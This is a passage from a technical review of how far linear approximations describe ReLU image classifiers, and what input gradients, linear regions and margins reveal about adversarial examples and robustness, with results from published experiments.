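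This calculation fails for ReLU networks. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the Hessian at a single input would imply that the linear approximation holds at any distance. Lee and colleagues had this problem on Caltech-256 and had to search for the largest gradient change with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many trial inputs.

### Counting boundaries or measuring bends

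Gamba and colleagues argued that region counts can misrepresent nonlinearity, and tested this by moving from one region boundary to the next in a chosen direction d. Earlier studies compared activation patterns at evenly spaced points, which misses any region that falls between two samples. At each point, Gamba and colleagues computed how far each unit was from switching along d. One forward pass gives this distance, −z_j/(∇z_j·d), for every unit. They took the smallest positive value, stepped just past that boundary and repeated. A minimum step of 10⁻⁶ guaranteed progress, and only 2 percent of the regions they found were that short or shorter.

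Their 1,024 paths stay close to real images. Each path starts at a training image and follows straight lines between copies of it shifted around a circle with a radius of four pixels. The networks were VGG8, a plain convolutional network with eight layers, and ResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections. They trained both on CIFAR-10, and VGG8 also on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

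They measured each path's region density and its absolute deviation, which for a straight segment from x₀ to x₁ is

‖x₁ − x₀‖ ∫₀¹ |f(x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀)) − [(1 − t)f(x₀) + t f(x₁)]| dt.

Gamba and colleagues compute this for each class score and combine the results with an l2 norm.

The two measures were nearly unrelated across paths, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27 depending on the network and its training. Gamba and colleagues then compared pairs of networks on the same paths. In each pair, one network should be more nonlinear because it had to fit wrong labels or was trained without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 paths on which each measure was higher for the network named first.

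| Comparison | VGG8 deviation | VGG8 density | ResNet18 deviation | ResNet18 density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation vs. with | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| 20% noisy labels vs. clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 100% noisy labels vs. clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained vs. untrained (no augmentation, clean labels) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

Deviation gave the expected order almost every time, though it did not separate 40 from 60 percent noisy labels in VGG8, or 60 from 80 percent in ResNet18. Density gave the opposite order for VGG8 with noisy labels and for ResNet18 without augmentation, and the 66 percent figure varied widely between training runs.

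The earlier result on network width came from ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent noisy labels. Density kept rising with width, but deviation was low in networks too narrow to fit the noise and peaked at a base width of 16, where training error first reached zero and test error was highest. Deviation and test error both fell as the base width increased to 64, which suggests that neighbouring regions had become more alike.

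This is good evidence against using region counts to measure nonlinearity. It is weaker evidence about how far the linear approximation stays accurate, because absolute deviation compares the network with a line between two known outputs, while the linear approximation extrapolates from one. For f(t) = ReLU(t − 0.01) on the interval from 0 to 1, the linear approximation at 0 is constant, so its error at 1 is 0.99, but the absolute deviation is only about 0.005. Like the gradient norm, absolute deviation also depends on the scale of the scores, so some of its increase with noisy labels could come from larger scores.

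### A test on ImageNet networks

A September 2026 experiment used the linear map from one region to design changes to an input. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, arranges that map as a "knowledge matrix" with one row per class. Each row lists every pixel's contribution to the class score, followed by one entry for all the biases. A pixel's contribution is its value times its gradient, and the entries in a row add up to exactly the class score.

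Armenta then used linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, to look for changes that would make a classifier assign an image to a chosen class. The classifiers were ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. None of the 54 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 5 percent would be unlikely.

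Armenta calls the failure structural. A likely reason is that the region around an image is too small to contain an input of another class, and the program's formula doesn't describe the network outside that region. DeepFool avoids this problem by repeatedly updating the gradient. FGSM doesn't update it, but its task is easier because any wrong class counts as a success and it doesn't need to predict the size of the change correctly.

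In the same paper, Armenta measured how much the local map changes under attack by comparing the matrix at the original image with the matrix at the attacked one, for six kinds of attack on the three networks. In the median case, the squared changes in the individual contributions added up to more than four times the squared change in the scores, so many of the changes must have cancelled. In a purely linear network, the changes from an FGSM step would tend to reinforce each other instead, because FGSM chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that the effects on the loss add up.

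Crossing more boundaries may cause some of this cancellation. In a pilot on a VGG network, the ratio of squared score change to squared contribution change was lower when more units had switched. The rank correlations were between −0.30 and −0.34 after controlling for the size of the score change. Armenta treats this explanation as a conjecture because the pilot covered one network and 200 images and did not directly control for perturbation size.

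### The range after adversarial training

The distance over which the approximation stays accurate also depends on how the network was trained. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured this distance for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They moved test images by increasing amounts, either in a random direction or in the direction of an attack, and compared the true outputs of the last hidden layer with the linear prediction. Their reference distance was the smallest attack size that fooled the ordinarily trained network on almost every image.

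The adversarially trained network stayed close to its linear approximation over that whole distance, even in the attack direction. The ordinary network deviated from its approximation much more. The largest singular value of its Jacobian, which is the greatest factor by which the linear map can stretch a perturbation, also increased away from the image. A linear approximation taken at the image would therefore tend to underestimate how much an attack can change the outputs.

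Roth and colleagues also checked how many units kept their on/off state when they added noise to the input. Adversarial training increased the share of unchanged units around test images but had no effect around random points in the input space, so it seems to enlarge linear regions only near the data.

Roth and colleagues' main theorem covers the case where the entire ball of permitted perturbations lies inside one activation region. For attacks that maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, PGD training is then equivalent, in the limit of very large gradient steps, to penalising how much the Jacobian can stretch a perturbation. Real perturbation balls usually cross region boundaries, so the theorem applies only approximately, and only where the Jacobian changes little across the ball. They did not extend the proof past the first boundary, because the effect of each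 crossing depends on the activation pattern and the exact weights. In their experiments, a network trained with the penalty alone was about as linear and as robust as the adversarially trained one.

The linearity result is hard to interpret because Roth and colleagues report the error in absolute terms, and adversarial training also makes the Jacobian smaller. A network whose outputs barely change will have a small linearization error even if that error is large relative to the change. The increase in unchanged units does not depend on the scale of the outputs, so it is stronger evidence that adversarial training makes the network more linear as well as flatter.

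## Are adversarial examples a result of linear behaviour?

Linear behaviour only partly explains adversarial examples, and the steepness of the gradient explains more. If a network is nearly linear around an image and its gradient is steep relative to the margin, many changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong answer. But a linear classifier can also be very robust, and ordinary image classifiers seem to be far from linear over the distance covered by a typical attack.

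### How small changes add up

Early explanations blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. Their argument needs three premises, the last of which they leave implicit:

1. Over the length of an adversarial perturbation, the network's scores are close to linear.
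2. Changes too small to notice in any one input can add up, over thousands of inputs, to a large change in a linear score.
3. That change is large compared with the margin.

As evidence that networks are nearly linear, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. ReLUs are piecewise linear, and engineers tune networks with S-shaped activation functions to stay mostly on the nearly straight part of the curve.

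The adding up is arithmetic. For a linear score w·x, the most damaging perturbation with l∞ norm ε moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score falls by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. Take a weight vector of length 1 whose entries all have the same size, 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018. If every input changes by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 8-bit brightness scale, the score moves by

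3,072 × 0.018 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

when all the signs line up. With random signs most of the terms cancel, and the typical movement is ε times the length of w, or about 0.03. The aligned perturbation is 55 times as effective as the random one, although both change every input by the same amount.

Whether 1.74 is enough depends on the margin. Suppose the pixel values have a typical size of 0.5 and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image. Then the terms in the score also mostly cancel, and the score has a typical size of 0.5. Changing every input by 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, a little over 2/255, brings a score of that size to zero.

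Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with FGSM. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of softmax regression, a linear classifier, to 99.9 percent and that of a maxout network, which is deep and piecewise linear, to 89.4 percent. Training the deep network on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, which is consistent with random noise cancelling in the sum above. These perturbations are large, at a quarter of the pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this size is reasonable because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits.

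The linear view may also explain why one adversarial example often fools several models. If the models all resemble the linear classifier that fits the same data, they should be vulnerable to changes in the same directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested softmax regression on adversarial examples made for the deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. The deep network and a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds only near stored reference points, did so in 54.3 percent of the cases where both were wrong.

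### Why the growth follows the square root of the dimension

The sum εmn grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, only if m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that m depends on n. Standard initialization gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, so that the unit's output has the same spread however many inputs it has. The typical weight therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and the sum grows like √n. Going from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels quadruples the number of inputs but only doubles the shift in the example, from 1.74 to 3.48.

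Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, in fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at initialization, the l2 norm of a score's gradient does not depend on the input dimension d, while its l1 norm, which matters for l∞ attacks, grows like √d. They assume that weights have mean zero and variance 2/(number of inputs to the unit), that weights in different layers are independent, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. The network's depth and layout have almost no effect, because a larger network has more paths from input to output but the average squared contribution of each path is smaller by the same factor. The theorem does not cover residual connections, and averaging neighbouring values inside the network makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts.

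Because training changes the weights, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After training, the l1 norm of the loss gradient still rose in proportion to √d. PGD changed the predictions for a greater share of the larger images, while ordinary accuracy was the same at every size. Stronger adversarial training with PGD weakened the trend and removed it at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

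A likely cause of the extra vulnerability is that the random initial weights differ between copies of a pixel. The copies are identical in every training image, so training does little to remove these differences, but an attacker can change each copy separately. A harder task cannot be the cause, because copying pixels adds no information. The number of inputs alone doesn't explain it either, because if a network gave each of four copies a quarter of the original pixel's weight, the l1 norm would be the same as before.

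In another experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design using penalties on the size of the loss gradient, one-step attacks, or PGD. All the methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and the gradient penalties also protected against multi-step attacks. If curvature had mattered much, PGD training should have done better, because PGD, unlike a gradient penalty, can adjust to changes in the gradient.

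This is good evidence that the loss is nearly linear, but only over very short distances. The attacks in that comparison changed each pixel by at most 0.5 percent of its range, and those in the image-size experiment by at most 0.08 percent, which is less than one step on an 8-bit scale. By comparison, a change of 8/255 is about 3 percent.

### Theorems for networks with random weights

The simple sum treats the whole network as one weight vector. Several theorems show that deep networks with random weights behave similarly. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) study fully connected ReLU networks with no biases, a single output and Gaussian weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They prove that for any fixed input x and almost all choices of weights, a perturbation with an l2 length of about ‖x‖/√d, up to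 logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. For an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, this length is about 0.5, compared with 1.74 for changing all 3,072 inputs by 8/255.

The proof scales x to length √d and the weights to their standard size, and then has four steps.

1. The output at x is small, at most about √(ln d).
2. The gradient is the product of the weight matrices, with zeros in the columns that belong to units that are off. A random matrix with far more columns than rows still stretches vectors in every direction after it loses a fixed share of its columns. As long as enough units are on in each layer, the gradient's length is therefore at least some constant c.
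3. Moving the input by a distance on the order of √(ln d) switches off only about ln d of the clearly active units in each layer. Enough units stay on, so the gradient is at least c everywhere in that neighbourhood.
4. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of √(ln d)/c lowers a positive output by at least √(ln d), which is enough to change its sign.

This proof requires the gradient to stay large but not to keep its direction, because the attacker can recompute it after every small step. The theorem therefore helps explain why PGD succeeds, but it does not show that the network is nearly linear or that FGSM's single step would be enough.

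*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) comes closer to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. Bubeck and colleagues had already proved that adversarial examples occur in general two-layer ReLU networks with random weights. The 2021 paper extends this result to any constant depth, provided that the layer widths are polynomially related, so the layers no longer have to narrow. It attributes the adversarial examples to these random networks computing functions that are very close to linear, and the error term in its bound shrinks as the networks get wider.

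The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for very wide random networks with L hidden layers and no biases, the l2 Lipschitz constant is √(d ln(eL)), up to a constant factor. The gradient at a single fixed input already has a length on the order of √d. With five hidden layers, the extra factor √(ln(eL)) is about 1.6, so no part of the input space is much steeper than the region around a typical input. The first-order distance estimate therefore cannot be much larger than the true distance to a sign change.

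The theorem requires each layer to have on the order of dL⁶ ln(eL) units. For d = 3,072 inputs and L = 5 hidden layers, that is about 125 million units per layer before any constant factor, far more than in the image classifiers in this literature.

### What changes after training

These theorems do not apply to trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on the inputs. Dirksen and colleagues report that later work proves that trained networks also have adversarial examples, under additional assumptions. All of these proofs, like those for random weights, rely on showing that the gradient at the input is large. Dirksen and colleagues also describe a separate result, the "law of robustness", which applies to a broad class of models. A model in this class that fits its training data exactly must have a large l2 Lipschitz constant unless it has many more parameters than training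 examples. However, the Lipschitz constant measures how steep the model is where it is steepest, which may be far from any given image.

Experiments suggest that the distance given by the random-weight theorem has roughly the right order of magnitude for small trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth two to eight, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The hidden layers all had the same width, so the networks did not meet the theorem's conditions even before training.

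Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, the loss gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images, and that this gap was larger for larger images. They suggest that away from the training data, networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had at initialization. This would explain why theorems about random weights are informative about trained networks. But part of the gap may come from the loss function, because the gradient of the standard training loss approaches zero when a network becomes confident in the right class and grows when it is confidently wrong, even if the slopes of its class scores are the same.

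### A linear classifier can be robust

The weakest of the three premises is that the total change is large compared with the margin. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, observe that the score w·x is also a sum over all the inputs. If adding pixels leaves the typical weights and pixel values unchanged, the score and the effect of the attack both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays the same.

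Tanay and Griffin tested this by training a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, using the original 28 × 28 images and versions enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation. The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Its error rate was 2.7 percent at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99 percent of the test digits, they needed perturbations with an l2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing these lengths by √d, which is 28 for the small images and 200 for the large ones, gives an average change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. If vulnerability had grown with √d, the change per pixel would have been about seven times smaller on the large images.

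This result is consistent with the experiment on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Training an SVM favours a short weight vector, and the vector is shortest when the weight is spread evenly over similar pixels. A neural network starts from random weights, which are uneven. The SVM's score is also a sum of terms that mostly have the same sign, so it grows like n, whereas the score in the earlier example was a sum of cancelling terms and would grow like √n if the weights kept their size.

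Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. With its weights scaled to length 1, an aligned change of 8/255 shifts the score by 5,000 × 0.0141 × 0.0314 ≈ 2.2, more than in the CIFAR-10 example. But the distance from either class to the decision boundary is 35. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then no longer see the original class either.

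Tanay and Griffin therefore propose instead that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data. This can happen if the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the input x₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ is always between −0.01 and 0.01. The signs of x₁ and x₁ + 20x₂ both classify every point correctly. The first boundary is at a distance of 1 from the data and the second at about 0.05, so a much smaller perturbation can change the second classifier's output, although both classifiers are linear. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images are an extreme case, because they do not vary at all along the differences between copied pixels.

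Finally, Tanay and Griffin argue from the appearance of the perturbations that linear models have a weaker form of the problem. Against a linear classifier on MNIST, the perturbation is plainly visible and looks like the average 3 minus the average 7. Against GoogLeNet on ImageNet photographs, it looks like faint noise. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. This objection is less convincing than their others because the two cases differ in the images as well as in the model.

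Tanay and Griffin refute the claim that linear behaviour is sufficient for adversarial examples. They accept that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples, and their own explanation applies even when the decision boundary is flat.

### Every linear piece between an image and its attack

Researchers can directly measure how close a network is to linear over the length of an attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that works through a ReLU network layer by layer to find every linear piece on the straight line between two inputs.

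1. A linear layer maps a straight segment to a straight segment, so it adds no breakpoints.
2. At a ReLU layer, each unit's weighted sum changes linearly along the segment, from q at one end to r at the other. If q and r have opposite signs, the unit switches at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. The algorithm collects these fractions and sorts them.
3. Each resulting piece is again a straight segment, so the algorithm repeats the procedure on it for the next layer. Linear maps preserve ratios along a line, which makes it easy to translate each new breakpoint back to a point between Q and R.

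Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with a toy network that scores loan applications by age and income. Along the line from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and $50,000, one unit's weighted sum rises from −1 to 2 and another's falls from 4 to −2. The first unit switches a third of the way along and the second two thirds, so the network is linear on each of three pieces of the line.

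The number of linear pieces along a line can grow exponentially with the number of layers in the worst case, but most units do not switch along a given line, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Its exact answer can also reveal behaviour that sampling misses. In a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions, it found a stretch of "strong left" advice that lay between the sample points in a "weak left" area.

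Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to the line between a test image and an FGSM-perturbed version that the network classified differently. For one bird image that the network labelled "cat" after a 3 percent FGSM step, they counted 213 linear pieces per unit of distance, compared with 129 in a random direction. If the image had 3,072 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and they measured l2 distance, the FGSM step crossed about 350 pieces.

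They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained by PGD and by DiffAI, which trains on guaranteed bounds for the outputs over a whole neighbourhood of each image. The table gives the median ratios of region density.

| Ratio | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM to random direction, ordinary network | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| FGSM to random direction, PGD-trained network | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| FGSM to random direction, DiffAI network | 0.98 | 1.67 |
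| Ordinary to DiffAI network, FGSM direction | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Ordinary to DiffAI network, random direction | 2.50 | 3.43 |
| Ordinary to PGD-trained network, FGSM direction | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary to PGD-trained network, random direction | 0.80 | 1.51 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude from the higher density of boundaries in the FGSM direction that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions, but the higher density does not establish this. A step along the gradient probably changes many units' weighted sums faster than a random step does, so more units switch. It also changes the score much faster, by a factor of 55 in the linear example. An FGSM step may therefore cross 1.8 times as many boundaries per unit of distance but far fewer per unit of change in the score.

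The result rules out the idea that an image and its adversarial version share a linear region. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation doesn't require a shared region, though, and Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that a roughly constant gradient would be enough. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each linear piece between it and the FGSM image, weighting each piece by its length. The difference averaged more than 250 percent across all the images they tested.

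This is the strongest evidence against near-linearity in ordinary networks, although a few images with a gradient close to zero could greatly raise such an average. It does not conflict with the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose perturbations were at most a sixth the size of a 3 percent step. The loss may be close to linear over 0.5 percent of the pixel range but far from linear over 3 percent.

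Another of Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments shows that the gradient changes more gradually than one would expect from the number of linear pieces. "Integrated gradients", a method for explaining predictions, averages the gradient along the line from a black image to the input image. On three CIFAR-10 networks, this line had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Averaging the gradients at 137, 150 and 269 evenly spaced points was enough to come within 5 percent of the exact result, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points. The standard rule for choosing the number of points gave errors of 24 to 45 percent. Neighbouring pieces must therefore have had similar gradients, but no single gradient could represent the whole line.

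The comparison between training methods raises a further problem for the claim that networks are "too linear". If linearity made networks fragile, robust networks should be less linear. But the DiffAI networks had about a third as many linear pieces as ordinary ones, and as few as a fifth as many on some lines. PGD training reduced the density of pieces on CIFAR-10 but slightly increased it on MNIST, so Sotoudeh and Thakur's summary that robust training makes networks more linear is too general. They leave open whether lower density contributes to robustness or results from it, a limitation that a NeurIPS reviewer of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also raised.

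### Is a useful direction enough?

Defenders of the linear explanation can reply that an attacker does not need to predict how far the score will fall. Goodfellow and colleagues write that the perturbation "need only have positive dot product with the gradient" of the loss and be large enough. When they increased the step size ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the model kept misclassifying it over a wide range of ε, so the direction mattered more than the exact step size.

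The gradient can change a lot along an attack step without making the step less effective. Suppose the gradient of the margin at the image is (1, 1), so that FGSM lowers both inputs equally. If the gradient later becomes (3.5, −1.5), it has changed by 250 percent of its original length, but the margin falls as fast as before because 3.5 − 1.5 = 1 + 1. Only the part of the change that lies along the step affects the linearization error, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's figure does not isolate that part.

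The success rate of FGSM supports the reply more directly. FGSM fools a deep network on 89.4 percent of test images using only one gradient per image, so in most cases the margin must have fallen along the fixed direction set by that gradient, whatever the gradient did in other directions.

However, accepting this reply means abandoning much of the original explanation. Any differentiable function, even a very robust one, falls at first in some direction, so the existence of such a direction cannot explain why a small step is enough. A small step is enough only if the gradient is large compared with the margin and the slope does not flatten out before the margin reaches zero, as it does in score (c) from the one-input example.

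The success of FGSM also does not show that a network is close to linear. In score (a), a step of 1 succeeds only because of the bend. The same may be true of some attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Roth and colleagues measured, because that network became steeper away from the image.

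## Does the input gradient predict how robust a model or an input is?

The input gradient partly predicts robustness. Robust image classifiers have much smaller gradients than fragile ones, and penalising the gradient during training makes a classifier more robust. But two models with equally small gradients can differ in robustness, and a model's gradient can be zero at an image even when a tiny change to that image would make the model misclassify it.

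### Deriving the distance estimate

The first-order distance estimate divides the margin m by the dual norm of its gradient g, because that norm limits how far a perturbation of a given size can lower the linear prediction. If an attacker can change every coordinate by at most ε, the fall is at most

ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁,

and the perturbation −ε sign(g) achieves it. If the attacker can instead move the input by an l2 distance of ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the fall to ε‖g‖₂, and a step straight against the gradient achieves it. Hölder's inequality extends the argument to any lp norm. The limit is ε‖g‖_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm.

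The linear prediction reaches zero when this fall equals the margin m, so the smallest perturbation that flips it has size m/‖g‖_q. Balda and colleagues suggest averaging this ratio over a test set to measure a model's robustness.

### Why DeepFool repeats the estimate

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned the estimate into an attack by repeating it from each new point until the prediction changes. With more than two classes, each step moves toward the class with the smallest ratio of score gap to gradient norm. The result often lies exactly on the decision boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2 percent to cross it.

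Repeating the step is necessary when the slope flattens before the score reaches zero. For example, the score 2 − ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(x − 1) is 1.5 at x = 0.5 and has slope −1 there, so the first step has length 1.5 and ends at x = 2. The score there is still 0.5, because the slope beyond x = 1 is only −0.5. The second step has length 1 and brings the score to zero at x = 3. The true distance is 2.5, so the first estimate was 40 percent too low.

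If the slope steepens instead, repeating the step doesn't help. On score (a) from the one-input example, the first step goes from 0.5 to 2, where the score is −3, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation twice as long as necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. A successful DeepFool attack therefore gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

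In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, DeepFool needed fewer than three steps on average. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19 percent of the image's l2 norm, compared with 4.7 percent for FGSM. This comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM limits the l∞ norm rather than the l2 norm, and it used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90 percent of them. On the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in the l2 norm but only about two to three times as large in the l∞ norm.

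### Do gradient norms rank models?

People who say that the gradient predicts robustness may mean that models with smaller gradients are more robust, or that within one model, inputs with larger distance estimates are harder to attack. Either can be true without the other. Halving every gradient in a model while keeping its margins would make the model more robust but leave the ranking of its inputs unchanged.

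In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the input gradients and robustness of six public networks, including two sizes of Swin, a transformer for images. They computed the l1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

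| Network | Training | Average gradient norm | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 3,013 | 0% |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 3,892 | 0% |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 2,408 | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 56.8 | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37.4 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 33.7 | 59.6% |

The gradient norm clearly separates the two kinds of training. It also orders the three robust networks correctly, but three are too few to establish a ranking, and they differ in ordinary accuracy. Such comparisons require images of the same size, because the l1 norm tends to grow with the number of inputs.

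A larger study shows what a gradient at the original image can miss. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top, on 994 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The attacker could move an image by an l2 distance of 0.25. For each correctly classified image, they computed three numbers, all in units of the largest fall in the margin that the linear approximation predicts:

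- λ, the margin, which in these units equals the first-order distance estimate divided by the attack radius;
- κ, the amount by which a one-step attack falls short of the linear prediction; and
- ρ, called drift, the further fall that PGD achieves beyond the one-step attack.

The image survives the attack if λ + κ − 1 − ρ is positive. If the linear approximation were exact, κ and ρ would be zero and the image would survive whenever λ was above 1. For score (a) at x = 0.5 and a radius of 1, λ is 1.5, but the one-step attack lowers the score by 2.5 instead of the predicted 1. So κ is −1.5, ρ is 0, and the sum is −1, which means the attack succeeds even though λ is above 1.

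Huang and colleagues used these numbers to predict which encoders would lose the most accuracy when PGD went from 10 steps to 200. One vision transformer's accuracy fell from 60.1 to 8.4 percent, while another encoder lost only 2 points. The share of images that survived 10 steps had almost no rank correlation with the drop in accuracy (−0.006), while the median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81. The confidence interval for that second correlation was wide, from 0.42 to 0.95, after Huang and colleagues allowed for the similarity of encoders from the same family. However, the correlation was also high in a separate group of encoders (0.88) and under l∞ attacks (0.82).

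The gradient norm contributed to this result, as the correlation dropped to 0.58 without dividing by the predicted fall. But drift measures what a single gradient does not capture, and on 600 saved perturbations it closely followed the part of PGD's gain that came from moving at right angles to the initial gradient. Drift also predicts how misleading a weak attack will be, which is different from predicting robustness.

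### Does the estimate rank inputs within one model?

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied how inputs rank by robustness in 32 adversarially robust classifiers, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They estimated each test image's l∞ distance to the decision boundary with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and compared this distance with the margin, without dividing the margin by the gradient.

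Kendall's rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 models. A correlation of 0.75 means that the margin puts about seven out of eight pairs of images in the right order. For the same 30 models, the margin was also good at detecting images for which an attacker could flip the model's prediction with a change of 8/255. A randomly chosen image of this kind had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust image 93 to 98 percent of the time.

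If the margin alone ranks images this well, the gradient norm must either vary little between images or vary in a way that mostly preserves the ranking. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the layers before the final one roughly preserve relative distances in the direction of the decision boundary. They support this with correlations among the distance to the boundary in pixel space, the distance to it in the last hidden layer, and the margin.

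The two exceptions had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Both came from training methods that try to increase the distance to the decision boundary directly, which may change the steepness by different amounts at different images. If so, dividing by the gradient might improve the ranking, but Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test this. They instead trained a small network to predict the distance using the last hidden layer's output, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. We can learn little from these results about ordinary classifiers, where nearly every image is close to the boundary.

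Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared gradient norms between images within a model. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average norm was 11 for images that survived 10-step PGD and 76 for the others. This gap overstates how well the gradient predicts whether an attack will succeed, because the second group includes images that the network misclassified before any attack. The overall average in the table above matches the two figures only if these images are included. They make up more than half of the second group, and the loss gradient is usually large on them.

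Huang and colleagues found that a linear prediction can be accurate by accident. For one vision transformer, they selected images that had similar values of λ and for which the drop in margin under 10-step PGD was within 10 percent of the prediction. Of the images where κ and ρ were both small, 91.7 percent withstood 200 steps of PGD, compared with 33.3 percent of those where κ and ρ were both large and cancelled each other.

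### Penalising the gradient on ImageNet

Correlations between gradient norms and robustness leave open whether small gradients cause robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by training Swin-B to have small gradients on unmodified images. The largest increase in the loss L that the linear approximation allows under an l∞ limit of ε is ε‖∇L‖₁. They therefore minimised

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇L‖₁,

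with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225, a constant that accounts for the rescaling of pixel values. The comparison model used adversarial training with three-step PGD. Both runs started from the same kind of pretrained network, and the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
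| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty gave 92 percent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63 percent of the computation. It needs the derivative of a derivative, so it takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training and two for ordinary training. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

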